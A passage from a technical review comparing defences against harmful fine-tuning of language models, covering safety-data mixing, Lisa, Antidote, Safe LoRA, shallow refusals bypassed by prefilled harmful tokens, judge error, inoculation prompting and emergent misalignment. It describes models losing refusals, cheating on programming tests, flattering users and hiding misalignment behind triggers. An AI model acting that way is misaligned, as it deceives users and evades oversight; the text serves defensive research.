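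The benefit of extra safety data shrinks again if the customer's host uses a later defence, to 5 points with Backdoor Enhanced Alignment and 1.3 with SafeInstr. On SAMSum, the benefit likewise falls from 7 points without a later defence to 2 or fewer with one. Extra safety data therefore helps most when a developer publishes its weights and can't rely on anyone downstream to add a defence, and helps less when the developer hosts all the fine-tuning itself.

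### Harmful and repetitive data

Hsiung and colleagues also used two data sets that they call harmful, each with 100 examples. "Pure Bad" pairs harmful requests with harmful answers, but "List" consists of harmless Alpaca examples, such as three tips for staying healthy.

The team built the List dataset by sorting Alpaca into 20 groups according to how Llama-2-7B-Chat represented the examples internally, then drawing 100 examples from a group of requests for lists. Training the model on them raised its harmfulness score from 0% to 56.33%, compared with 75% for openly harmful examples. The team believes the narrowness of the data caused the increase, because the model fits one pattern closely and loses other behaviour. A narrow group from Dolly produced an even higher score, 68.67%, but the examples the team prints from it are mostly lists too, so the list format could still be the cause.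 Either way, a tutoring firm that trains on a hundred worksheets with identical layouts has some reason to worry.

For the main experiment, the team raised the share of safety examples to 10% for both later defences.

| Customer's data | Defence during fine-tuning | No safety data before release | Full safety data before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | None | 79.00% | 69.67% |
| List | SafeInstr | 54.67% | 60.67% |
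| List | Backdoor Enhanced Alignment | 14.00% | 53.67% |
| Pure Bad | None | 75.33% | 64.00% |
| Pure Bad | SafeInstr | 49.00% | 44.33% |
| Pure Bad | Backdoor Enhanced Alignment | 24.67% | 27.33% |

Full safety data lowered the score by only 9 to 11 points when there was no later defence. With a later defence, it coincided with a higher score in three of the four comparisons, so the paper's general claim that the two measures together "Strengthen Guardrails More Than Either Alone" does not hold in those three.

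Two of the increases are small enough to be chance. The jump from 14.00% to 53.67% is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test questions. It also doesn't depend on one odd model with full safety data, because the six models with 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples all scored between 58% and 64%. The remaining possibility is that the single run that produced 14.00% was a fluke.

The effect could also plausibly be real. Ten percent of List is only about ten safety examples. A model that already refuses harmful requests is already likely to produce those ten refusals, so training on them would hardly change its weights and would do little to link refusing with the secret phrase. A model that has never learned to refuse would have to learn it from those examples, all of which contain the phrase. Alpaca's 520 marked examples may have been enough to form the link in either model. Repeating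 the List experiment with more marked examples could test this explanation.

These results give a provider reason to set a minimum number of safety examples for small fine-tuning jobs, as well as a percentage, and to test the defence on the model it will serve. They do not justify releasing a model without safety training.

### When safety data resembles the customer's data

The main subject of the paper is which safety examples to use. Hsiung and colleagues expected refusals to wear off faster when the safety data resembled the customer's data. To measure resemblance, they ran both through a model with no safety training and recorded its internal activity at the last token of each answer. The similarity of a safety example *z*′ to the customer's data *D* is then

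$$s(z')=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{z\in D}\frac{f(z)\cdot f(z')}{\|f(z)\|\,\|f(z')\|}$$

where *f* is the recorded activity, a long list of numbers. Each term is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when two such lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For each customer data set, the team ranked all 7,774 safety examples by this score and trained separate models on the most similar and the least similar.

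With 1,000 examples, the two kinds of model were almost equally safe at release, scoring 21.67% for the most similar and 21.33% for the least similar. The scores rose to 55.00% and 47.67% after SAMSum training, and to 48.33% and 45.33% after Alpaca training. As with safety pretraining, a test at release would not have shown this difference.

The less similar safety data gave the lower score in 35 of 36 comparisons without a later defence, across five models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 families. It also did so in all 16 comparisons with a later defence on Llama-2-7B. The benefit is given as up to 10.33 points in the abstract, but the appendix has larger gaps, including 20 points for Gemma-2-2B after SAMSum.

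The size of the effect is less certain. After Alpaca training, the model with 1,000 random examples scored 56.33%, worse than either extreme, although random selection should land in the middle. Chance differences between runs can evidently be as large as many of the gaps. Scores at release were also most clearly even on Llama-2-7B. With 5,000 examples, Llama-2-13B already scored 16.67% at release with the most similar data and 10.33% with the least, and that gap narrowed slightly after Alpaca training.

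Hsiung and colleagues suggest that the effect occurs because similar examples activate the same internal pathways, so the customer's training concentrates its changes on the weights that hold the refusals. They tracked three models with 1,000 safety examples each during Pure Bad training. After five steps, the model with the most similar data had reached 73.33%, and the other two 70.33%. After 20 steps, all three were between 79% and 82%. These results fit the explanation, but all three models lost most of their safety within five steps, and in the main results for the same task they finished within a third of a point of each other.

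Developers would find it hard to apply this finding before release because one model serves thousands of customers, and safety data that differs from one customer's homework-help data may closely resemble another's medical-advice data. Discarding the similar examples doesn't help much either. The model trained on the 5,000 least similar examples scored 39.67% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, compared with 32.33% for the model trained on all 7,774.

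A provider that has several released models, and the safety data used to train each one, can compare that data with a customer's data and recommend the model whose safety data is least similar. This took Hsiung and colleagues about 5 to 10 minutes on one GPU per customer data set.

### Higher learning rates and longer training

Hsiung and colleagues used one set of training settings for each type of data, but real customers choose different ones. In the *Antidote* paper, Huang and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. They compared their own repair method with two alignment-stage defences, RepNoise and Vaccine, and two fine-tuning-stage defences, Lisa and LDIFS, which penalises changes in the model's internal representations. Huang's team also designed Vaccine and Lisa.

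The customer's data contained 5,000 examples, 20% of them harmful and the rest GSM8K mathematics problems. Each cell gives the harmfulness score, with mathematics accuracy in brackets.

| Method | Learning rate 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80.1% (23.1%) | 77.8% (21.9%) | 79.8% (23.3%) |
| RepNoise | 79.0% (24.9%) | 80.2% (23.5%) | 75.5% (24.7%) |
| Vaccine | 79.4% (25.5%) | 80.6% (24.2%) | 77.5% (25.8%) |
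| Lisa | 64.4% (13.6%) | 73.2% (21.9%) | 77.3% (24.7%) |
| LDIFS | 59.0% (5.4%) | 68.5% (6.1%) | 78.5% (14.1%) |
| Antidote | 65.6% (17.5%) | 65.3% (16.1%) | 68.8% (20.4%) |

At the lowest of these rates, the fine-tuning-stage defences look much better than the alignment-stage ones, which hardly helped, but the accuracy figures show that the models with Lisa and LDIFS had learned little mathematics. At the middle rate, Lisa matched the accuracy of training without a defence (21.9%) and had a safety advantage of 4.6 points. At the highest rate, Lisa and RepNoise were equally accurate, and RepNoise was slightly safer.

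Longer training had a similar effect. Between five and ten passes, Lisa's harmfulness score rose from 54.8% to 71.5% and its accuracy rose from 4.5% to 21.7%. The model learned the customer's task and harmful answers at about the same time. After 40 passes, Lisa's harmfulness score was 75.0%, compared with 78.7% for no defence and just over 80% for Vaccine and RepNoise. Antidote's was lower, at 63.6%, but its accuracy was 13.9%, compared with 24.6% for no defence.

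So Lisa's advantage over the alignment-stage methods came mostly from restricting the customer's training. A customer who notices poor results will raise the learning rate or train for longer, which will remove much of the protection.

The alignment-stage methods, RepNoise and Vaccine, protected better than Lisa and Antidote when the fine-tuning data was clean, but worse when 5% of it was harmful. After training on film reviews with no harmful examples, RepNoise scored 42.4% and Vaccine 44.8%, compared with 52.3% for no defence (lower is better). Lisa, LDIFS and Antidote were all within a point of the undefended score. When 5% of the data was harmful, Lisa scored 60.9% and Antidote 61.2%, while RepNoise and Vaccine were both a little worse than the undefended 76.7%.

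This weakly favours the alignment-stage methods for a benign customer like the tutoring firm. Most of Vaccine's lead may predate the customer's training. At a learning rate so low that the models learned almost no mathematics, Vaccine scored 46.5% and the undefended model 52.8%. The starting models also gave unsafe answers about half the time, which makes them a poor guide to a commercial model.

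### Combining defences from several stages

Since the methods fail in different conditions, a provider might hope to cover the gaps by combining several. In *Antibody*, Nguyen and colleagues give a reason this could work. After their pre-release step, harmful examples barely affect the model when the customer's training begins. This may not last once the customer's other examples have changed the weights, so a second defence that reduces the influence of suspicious examples can take over.

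Test results for other combinations are mixed. In the *Lisa* paper, Huang and colleagues combined Vaccine before release with Lisa during fine-tuning. The pair had the lowest harmfulness score in every test. Its score averaged 23% lower than Vaccine's alone but only 6.72% lower than Lisa's alone, and accuracy fell by less than one point. Most of the combined protection therefore came from Lisa. Lisa also reduced the harm that remained after the team filtered the customer's data.

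Adding a third stage undid some of the benefit of adding a second. In the *Antidote* experiments, on film reviews with 10% to 50% harmful examples, Antidote alone had an average score of 63.4%, where lower is better. Adding Vaccine lowered it to 61.0%, and adding Lisa to 61.2%. Adding both gave 62.7%, compared with about 58.7% if the gains had been additive. These differences are small and could shift in a repeat, but they give a provider no reason to pay for all three.

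### When the provider has the wrong harmful examples

Alignment-stage defences such as Booster need harmful examples for training, but a developer can't know what its customers will upload. In *Jailbreak to Protect*, Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026) compared their own method, Buffer-and-Reinforce, with the alternatives when the developer's harmful examples came from one collection and the customer's from another.

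Before any customer arrives, Buffer-and-Reinforce trains two removable LoRA additions, one that makes the model comply with harmful requests and one that teaches it to refuse them. The provider attaches the first, frozen, during the customer's training. Because the model already gives harmful answers in that state, it learns little from any harmful examples in the customer's data. The provider then removes the first addition and merges in parts of the second. The customer's data in this test was 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest from GSM8K.

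| Method | Harmfulness score | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 57.2% | 37.9% |
| Vaccine | 60.9% | 27.4% |
| Booster | 58.1% | 40.0% |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | 8.4% | 77.5% |

The gap is too large to take at face value. According to the text, the three alignment-stage methods ran on "LLaMA3-8B", which is normally the name of Meta's pretrained model. The last row is identical to the team's main result on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained extensively to follow instructions. That model reached 68.4% accuracy after fine-tuning with no defence, so the low accuracies in the table are probably due in large part to the starting model. The comparison also has no undefended row for the first three methods, so it is impossible to tell how much they helped.

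Ham and colleagues attribute the poor safety scores to the mismatch between the two collections, because a defence can become too specialised in the provider's examples. This may be part of the reason, but Vaccine and RepNoise also did no better than no defence on most of the contaminated data in Huang and colleagues' experiments, where the provider's and the customer's harmful examples came from the same collection. To isolate the effect of the mismatch, Ham and colleagues would have needed to run the three methods with matching data too. They did test their own method both ways, and it scored 13.5% with matching data and 8.4% without, so it at least doesn't depend on a match.

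The paper's main results are easier to interpret because every method starts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On the same contaminated data, the harmfulness score was 75.2% without a defence, about 27% with Lisa, 26% with Safe LoRA and 25% with Antidote. Lisa did far better here than in the *Antidote* experiments, and its accuracy matched or slightly exceeded that of undefended training. The customer's training was also much gentler, with three passes through 1,000 examples instead of 20 passes through 5,000, and a tenth of the learning rate.

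For the tutoring firm, the best evidence in the paper is the test with no harmful examples. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 19.2% of the requests before fine-tuning and 33.0% after undefended training on clean mathematics problems. When the provider mixed 100 safety examples into the customer's 1,000, the unsafe rate fell to 7.9%, about the same as the 8.7% for Buffer-and-Reinforce. Buffer-and-Reinforce, the more elaborate method, solved more of the mathematics problems, 76.0% against 70.4% for simple mixing. It was clearly safer only when the data was contaminated. With half the examples harmful, the unsafe rate was 66.3% for simple mixing and 8.2% for Buffer-and-Reinforce, but a provider that screens its customers' data should rarely train on a set like that.

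## How far can the published comparisons be trusted?

A developer that takes such scores at face value will move money towards whichever measure seems to remove the most unsafe answers. In most of these studies an automated judge, usually another language model, decides which answers are unsafe, and its mistakes end up in the score. If *H* is the true share of unsafe answers, the measured share is

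$$H_{\text{measured}}=sH+f(1-H)$$

where *s* is the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches and *f* is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags.

Huang and colleagues checked the classifier behind their own harmfulness scores. It missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. With those error rates, models with true scores of 30% and 10% would be scored at 30.2% and 12.5%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to about 18, but the safer model still scores lower, so the budget would still go to the better defence.

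A developer can misallocate the budget when the judge makes more mistakes on one model than on the other. Suppose fine-tuning leaves a model writing nonsense, and the judge wrongly flags 40% of its safe answers. A true harmfulness score of 10% would then be measured as about 45%. A repair tool that only restored normal sentences would seem to reduce harm by about 33 points, and the developer might pay for it with money meant for refusal training.

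### When a one-letter answer counts as unsafe

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this. The researchers fine-tuned four small released models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on five harmless data sets. Alpaca, GSM8K and the science set Science10k train a model to write sentences. ARC trains it to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and BoolQ trains it to answer "True" or "False".

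For each model and data set, the team tried four LoRA settings, varying the size of the added matrices and which layers received them. They saved the model after each of five passes through the data, producing 400 versions in all. Each version answered 1,840 harmful requests from four collections. The team judged the answers mainly with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta.

Models trained on ARC or BoolQ often gave one-letter or one-word replies to the harmful requests too, and Llama Guard marked many of these as unsafe. When asked for help hiding the evidence of a murder, one Llama model answered "FALSE", which Llama Guard flagged. After ARC training, the most accurate version of Qwen3-4B had a harmfulness score of 48.7%, up from 27.0% before training. Across the saved versions of that model, the score tended to rise with perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to another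 language model and a rough sign of incoherence.

Counting every such reply as safe would also be a mistake, because "True" can be a harmful answer to a prejudiced yes-or-no question. For a tutor that marks multiple-choice quizzes, Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting the safety questions as multiple-choice questions, which is closer to how pupils would use the tutor.

Other judges are unreliable too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four of them, including Llama Guard 3, with human labels on answers to adversarial prompts. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. That result probably overstates the problem for ordinary tests, because the researchers labelled only answers that another judge had already scored as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. Still, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 answers that judge had scored as harmful to be so.

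The same researchers suggest multiplying the measured score by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people agree are harmful. In the nonsense-writing example, people would agree with about a fifth of the flags, so the model's score would fall from 45% to about 9%. The remaining error comes from unsafe answers the judge missed.

### Choosing settings by task accuracy

Researchers also have to decide how to train the customer's model, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that many of these choices are arbitrary. The experiments on Safe LoRA and a similar method, SaLoRA, used different layers, learning rates, numbers of passes, harmful questions and judges. The team wants researchers to choose settings as a real customer normally would, by keeping those that give the best accuracy on examples held back from training, and to measure safety afterwards. This would rule out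 comparisons in which a defence looks safe because the customer's model has learned almost nothing.

They tried it on Safe LoRA, which trims the customer's update after training. The table shows task accuracy, then harmfulness score. Each entry comes from either the most accurate or the safest saved version.

| Task and model | No defence, most accurate | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, safest |
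|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 1B | 35.8% / 11.2% | 32.7% / 7.2% | 31.1% / 5.7% |
| GSM8K, Llama 8B | 68.5% / 6.9% | 67.8% / 3.2% | 49.7% / 2.5% |
| GSM8K, Qwen 4B | 72.8% / 8.5% | 79.1% / 6.9% | 78.1% / 6.6% |
| GSM8K, Qwen 8B | 76.8% / 7.0% | 81.6% / 5.9% | 71.0% / 5.1% |
| Science10k, Llama 1B | 55.4% / 10.8% | 47.4% / 8.3% | 46.3% / 6.0% |
| Science10k, Llama 8B | 74.1% / 3.6% | 69.9% / 6.7% | 67.7% / 3.3% |
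| Science10k, Qwen 4B | 75.3% / 14.2% | 76.8% / 8.3% | 76.8% / 8.3% |
| Science10k, Qwen 8B | 77.7% / 5.7% | 75.9% / 9.7% | 67.8% / 6.6% |

On GSM8K with the larger Llama, the most accurate Safe LoRA version lost less than a point of accuracy and more than halved the harmfulness score. Picking the safest version instead would have lowered accuracy by almost 19 points, too large a loss for a tutoring firm, and improved safety by only a further 0.7 points. On Science10k, the most accurate Safe LoRA version of each 8B model was less accurate and more harmful than the undefended version.

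Including ARC and BoolQ, there are 16 model-task pairs. The safest Safe LoRA version was less harmful than the undefended model in 15 of them. The most accurate version was clearly less harmful in only 10 and more harmful in four. Vishnubhotla and colleagues say that Safe LoRA improved safety for both Llama models on all four tasks, but for the larger model this holds only if the customer picks the safest version. Choosing the lowest of many scores also favours versions that scored low by chance.

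The largest improvement, from 48.7% to 5.7% for Qwen3-4B on ARC, is probably partly due to judge error, because Safe LoRA also made the answers more coherent.

The team kept the learning rate fixed, which is a real gap in the search. Nguyen and colleagues found that Booster's harmfulness score rose quickly with the learning rate, and also rose when they increased the number of passes from 10 to 100. However, they were testing Booster as a rival to their own method.

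### Refusing and being harmless are different

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also scored the Alpaca-trained models with a judge from SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests. This judge checks whether the model complied. Compliance scores were generally higher than harmfulness scores, because a model can answer a bad request without writing anything dangerous. For the smallest Llama model, compliance rose overall between the first and fifth passes while harmfulness fell.

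In one example from *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) asked two fine-tuned models for insults to use on a relative at dinner. The Llama model wrote a bland remark about the economy, and the Mistral model wrote a list of insults. The SORRY-Bench judge counted both as compliance, but a toxicity detector scored the remark 0.04 out of 1 and the list 0.90.

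The choice of measure may partly explain why studies disagree about the effect of longer training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness generally rose over the first pass or two and then fell, while Fraser and colleagues found that compliance rose or stayed high. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that safety steadily worsened with more passes, even on mathematics and code. A model could well become more willing to answer while its answers become less dangerous. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the two measures agreed better for larger models. The learning rates in the first two studies also differed by a factor of ten.

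Even with a single judge, the choice of questions can reverse a conclusion. After GSM8K training, the larger Llama model was safer than the released model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on 500 clearly harmful requests from BeaverTails. A developer's choice between these two tests would therefore determine whether they budget for a later defence.

### How much scores vary by chance

Fraser and colleagues tested 150 fine-tuned versions of two small models. They trained each model five times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, the compliance score after four passes ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds.

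Part of that spread came from temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely word. At 0.7, which is more typical of real use, the Llama models scored higher on average than at 0, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. Scores also changed when the team retested exactly the same model at 0.7. In response to a request for abuse of Asian students, one model produced a rebuke on one attempt and the abuse on another.

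A range of nine points over five runs suggests a standard deviation of roughly four. Two single runs then have to differ by about 11 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With five runs on each side, a difference of about 6 points between the averages is enough. These figures come from the worst case on a very small model, and larger models may vary less.

Many published gaps are smaller than 11 points. For example, Hsiung and colleagues found a seven-point advantage for dissimilar safety data after SAMSum training, which would be weak evidence alone. But dissimilar data did better in 35 of 36 comparisons, which is much stronger evidence that the effect exists, though not of its size.

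### Why the headline numbers can't be ranked

Defence papers also test against different attacks. Huang and colleagues list the attacks that designers used to test 31 defences. The designers tested ten defences against only harmless data, 11 against only harmful data, and 10 against both. They tested seven of the eight alignment-stage defences against harmful data, compared with nine of the 16 fine-tuning-stage ones. Comparing average headline scores would make the alignment stage look worse partly because its tests were harder.

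The starting models differ by stage too. In the survey's larger table of defences, eight of the 11 alignment-stage methods start from models without safety training and add it. Twelve of the 17 fine-tuning-stage methods start from models that already have safety training, often done by a large company. Huang and colleagues decline to say which type of defence works best against which attack. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same obstacle to comparison, and its team reran representative methods under shared conditions where possible.

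Even on the same model, the ranking of two defences can change with the fine-tuning data. In *SafeTuneBed*, Hossain and colleagues tested Vaccine and Lisa on a Llama 2 chat model. After fine-tuning on clean data, models with Vaccine failed to refuse 12–25% of harmful requests, and models with Lisa up to 39%. When 30% of the Alpaca data was harmful, the order reversed, to 38.5% with Vaccine and 18.6% with Lisa. So the better choice for a developer depends on how much harmful data its customers are likely to use.

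### A fair comparison across stages

Suppose the developer has $60,000 to divide and expects 6,000 fine-tuning jobs. It could run the comparison as follows.

1. Start from one pretrained model with one course of ordinary safety training, and prepare four options. One adds nothing, as a reference. Another spends the full $60,000 before release. A third spends it on a later defence, at $10 per job. The last spends half at each stage. Staff time counts towards the total.

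2. Give every option the same customer data: tutoring transcripts, multiple-choice quizzes and something unrelated, such as insurance questions. Prepare a clean copy of each and a copy in which 2% of the examples are harmful.

3. Allow the same number of trial runs for tuning each defence, using safety questions that won't appear in the final test. For ordinary customers, search for the learning rate, number of passes and LoRA settings that give the best task accuracy. For deliberate misusers, search for the most harmful result, as Hossain and colleagues did for *TamperBench*.

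4. Compare harmfulness at equal accuracy. If the undefended tutor solves 68% of the test problems, the developer might set a target of 65%, save each model regularly during training, and test the first version that reaches it. An option that never reaches the target has failed the customer, however safe it looks.

5. Use several judges, and report refusals, harmful answers and incoherent answers separately. For *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), researchers took a majority vote of three models and told them to treat incoherent answers as safe. The vote agreed with human labels about 94% of the time. That rule could make a defence that wrecks the model look safe, which is why incoherent answers need their own count. Judges can also share a blind spot. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), they are generally poor at spotting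 unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. People should therefore check a few hundred answers from each option, including some that the judges passed.

6. Run every job five times with different seeds, and test at the temperatures customers can use. Four options, six data sets and five seeds make 120 jobs. Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI $17.42 in 2025 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca, and at that price the jobs would cost about $2,100, before any tuning. The safety training before release varies by chance too, so the developer should repeat it at least once.

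7. Continue the harmful training jobs beyond the point where a defence first appears to work, alongside an undefended model with the same settings. In *A Few Steps Further* (2026), researchers tested six defences on four models, and continued training raised harmfulness in all 72 defended runs. At the highest learning rate, none of the defences left Llama 3.1 more than 0.013 away from the undefended model's score.

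## Which findings carry over from one stage to the other?

A developer could skip some of those 120 jobs if results from one stage also held at the other. Some methods work at both stages, but their ranking often changes from one stage to the other. Harmfulness scores at release are worst at predicting scores after fine-tuning for models that already look safe, which are the ones a developer would consider releasing.

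Training on ordinary refusal data is the simplest example of a method that carries over. In Hsiung and colleagues' experiments, it lowered the harmfulness score after fine-tuning on Alpaca by about 23 points, whether the developer used the refusal data before release or the provider mixed it into the customer's fine-tuning data.

### Refusals that are only a few words deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and they base a remedy for each stage on this finding. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers began each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model can therefore look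 safe when it has learned little more than how to begin a refusal.

If something gets Llama-2-7B-Chat past the first few tokens of its answer without a refusal, little prevents it from replying harmfully. When an answer already contained five tokens of a harmful reply, the model completed it harmfully 42.1% of the time.

Fine-tuning changes the same early tokens most, even when the data is harmless. Safety-trained models assign very high probability to openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while a customer's examples often go straight to the answer. This mismatch produces large gradients at the first few tokens, and the team suspects that the resulting large updates also disturb how refusals begin. When they trained Llama on SAMSum's conversation summaries, the harmfulness score reached 22.1% after ten steps and only 25.5% after more than 600. Tutoring transcripts that begin "Look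 at question 3 again" could have a similar effect.

The pre-release remedy teaches the model to recover from a bad start. Each training example consists of a harmful request *x*, the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer *h*, and then a refusal *r*. The training minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

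where π_θ is the probability that the model gives to an answer. The second term preserves usefulness by training the model on its own earlier answers *y*′ to harmless Alpaca instructions *x*′. The researchers set α to 0.2 and used 256 harmful requests. Half the time *k* was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. Meta hasn't published its safety-training process, so they gave the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat this training as an extra round. Afterwards, it completed only 2.8% of the answers that began with five harmful tokens.

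The fine-tuning remedy leaves the released model alone and restrains the customer's training instead, using the loss

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{released}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)\right]$$

Here *D* is the customer's data, *y_t* is the token at position *t* of an answer, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. β_t controls how strongly the loss limits change at each position.

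The gradient shows more clearly what this does. If training has made a token *R* times as probable as it was in the released model, the loss multiplies the usual gradient for that token by

$$\frac{2}{1+R^{\beta_t}}$$

At the start, *R* is 1 and the training is ordinary fine-tuning. Once a token has become ten times as probable, the multiplier falls to 0.02 if β_t is 2, but only to 0.89 if β_t is 0.1. The team set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so a tutoring model could learn new lessons but would struggle to change how its answers begin.

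Because the constraint has no effect at the first step, they also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, a common practice called warmup. The table shows harmfulness scores for Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning.

| Customer's data | No change | Warmup only | Recovery examples before fine-tuning | Constrained loss with warmup | Recovery examples, constrained loss and warmup |
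|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 55.2% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| SAMSum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 2.1% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.3% |

For harmless data, most of the apparent benefit of the constrained loss comes from the warmup. On SAMSum, warmup alone did almost as well as warmup with the constrained loss, and the loss without warmup left the score at 23.1%. Qi, Panda and colleagues credit the loss with most of the improvement, which is true for the harmful examples but not for SAMSum. A provider that doesn't already use warmup should probably try it before anything more elaborate.

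The diagnosis carries over between stages better than the amount of protection. Recovery training and the constrained loss both worked on harmless data, but recovery training still left a score of 55.2% against harmful examples. Half of that training consisted of ordinary refusals, so some of its benefit may be unrelated to depth. The constrained loss was much stronger against harmful data, but it lowered GSM8K accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%, and it can't protect an open-weight model from someone who chooses a different loss.

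Preference training can also extend safety beyond the opening of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as much in total as standard DPO. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

### Inoculation prompting

Some customers' data teaches a model a bad habit along with a useful skill. In October 2025, two teams published the same remedy and agreed to call it inoculation prompting. Each training prompt includes an added instruction to show the bad habit, and developers leave the instruction out when the model is in use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that the instruction makes the habit less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

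One experiment used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered other questions in English but still often used capitals.

An experiment by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, is closer to the tutoring firm's situation. They trained a small model, Gemma 2B Instruct, on conversations in which a user proposes a solution to a mathematics problem and the model praises it before working through the problem. Because the user was always right in training, the model learned to agree with wrong answers too. Most training instructions that said the user was correct, or told the model to act as though they were, reduced this flattery, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the same kind of problem. But the effect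 depended heavily on wording, and "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

Inoculation prompting worked on both pretrained and released models. Wichers and colleagues trained the pretrained Qwen-2-7B on cheating answers to programming problems, which pass only the test shown in the prompt. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote more correct programs than before training, even though every training example was a cheat. The instruction-trained Mixtral also improved slightly.

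Choosing a prompt is harder with a pretrained model. In four of five cases, prompts that elicited the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training also tended to protect better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. A provider could use this to screen candidate prompts cheaply. The screening failed for Qwen-2-7B, probably because pretrained models don't reliably follow instructions.

Wichers and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning. They mention concurrent work in which Ariana Azarbal and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning, using one prompt to generate answers and another to train on them. This would be useful to a developer before release, since reinforcement learning can reward a model for cheating.

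Inoculation has limits at both stages. Someone has to know about the bad habit beforehand, and preliminary results suggest that the protection weakens with longer training. Two of the six models Wichers and colleagues tested also became more willing to misbehave when asked to. A firm that writes its own standing instructions for a tutor should therefore test the tutor with those instructions in place.

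### Defences against emergent misalignment

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues called this effect "emergent misalignment" in 2025, after models they had trained to write insecure code began expressing hostile views about humans. It can also arise before release, as Evan Hubinger and colleagues reported later that year in models that had learned to cheat during production reinforcement learning.

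Tan, Woodruff and colleagues greatly reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts. This worked for training data on insecure code, cheating, and even harmless but unpopular tastes in art and music. However, some instructions could still bring out the misalignment when the model was in use, including "You write insecure code", which had not appeared in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment until a trigger like this appears in the context.

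Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared inoculation with other defences in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on subtly bad answers about programming, law, medicine or security, then asked the models general questions unrelated to the training. They also trained a smaller Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K with reinforcement learning to see whether each defence hindered learning.

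The persona vector defence works a little like inoculation. It adds a pattern associated with "evil" answers to the model's internal activity during training, so that the training itself does less to produce that pattern. The KL penalty penalises changes to the model's next-token probabilities. The other two defences mix in examples of helpful answers to harmless questions, equal to 5% of the customer's data.

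The first two numeric columns show the share of misaligned answers to the general questions, averaged over the four data sets, with one training run for each. The last column shows mathematics accuracy after reinforcement learning, averaged over three runs.

| Defence | Misaligned, 7B | Misaligned, 32B | Accuracy after reinforcement learning, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 30.3% | 90.7% |
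| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 4.5% | 91.0% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 0.6% | 38.3% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 2.8% | 87.7% |
| Random helpful examples | 2.2% | 5.2% | 91.3% |
| Selected helpful examples | 1.0% | 4.5% | not tested |

The persona vector was the best defence in supervised fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning it left the 3B model solving far fewer problems than the 66.3% it had solved before training. A weaker version of the vector only stopped the model from improving. A developer therefore can't assume that a defence tested on customers' supervised jobs will be safe to use in its own reinforcement learning, or in a reinforcement learning service for customers.

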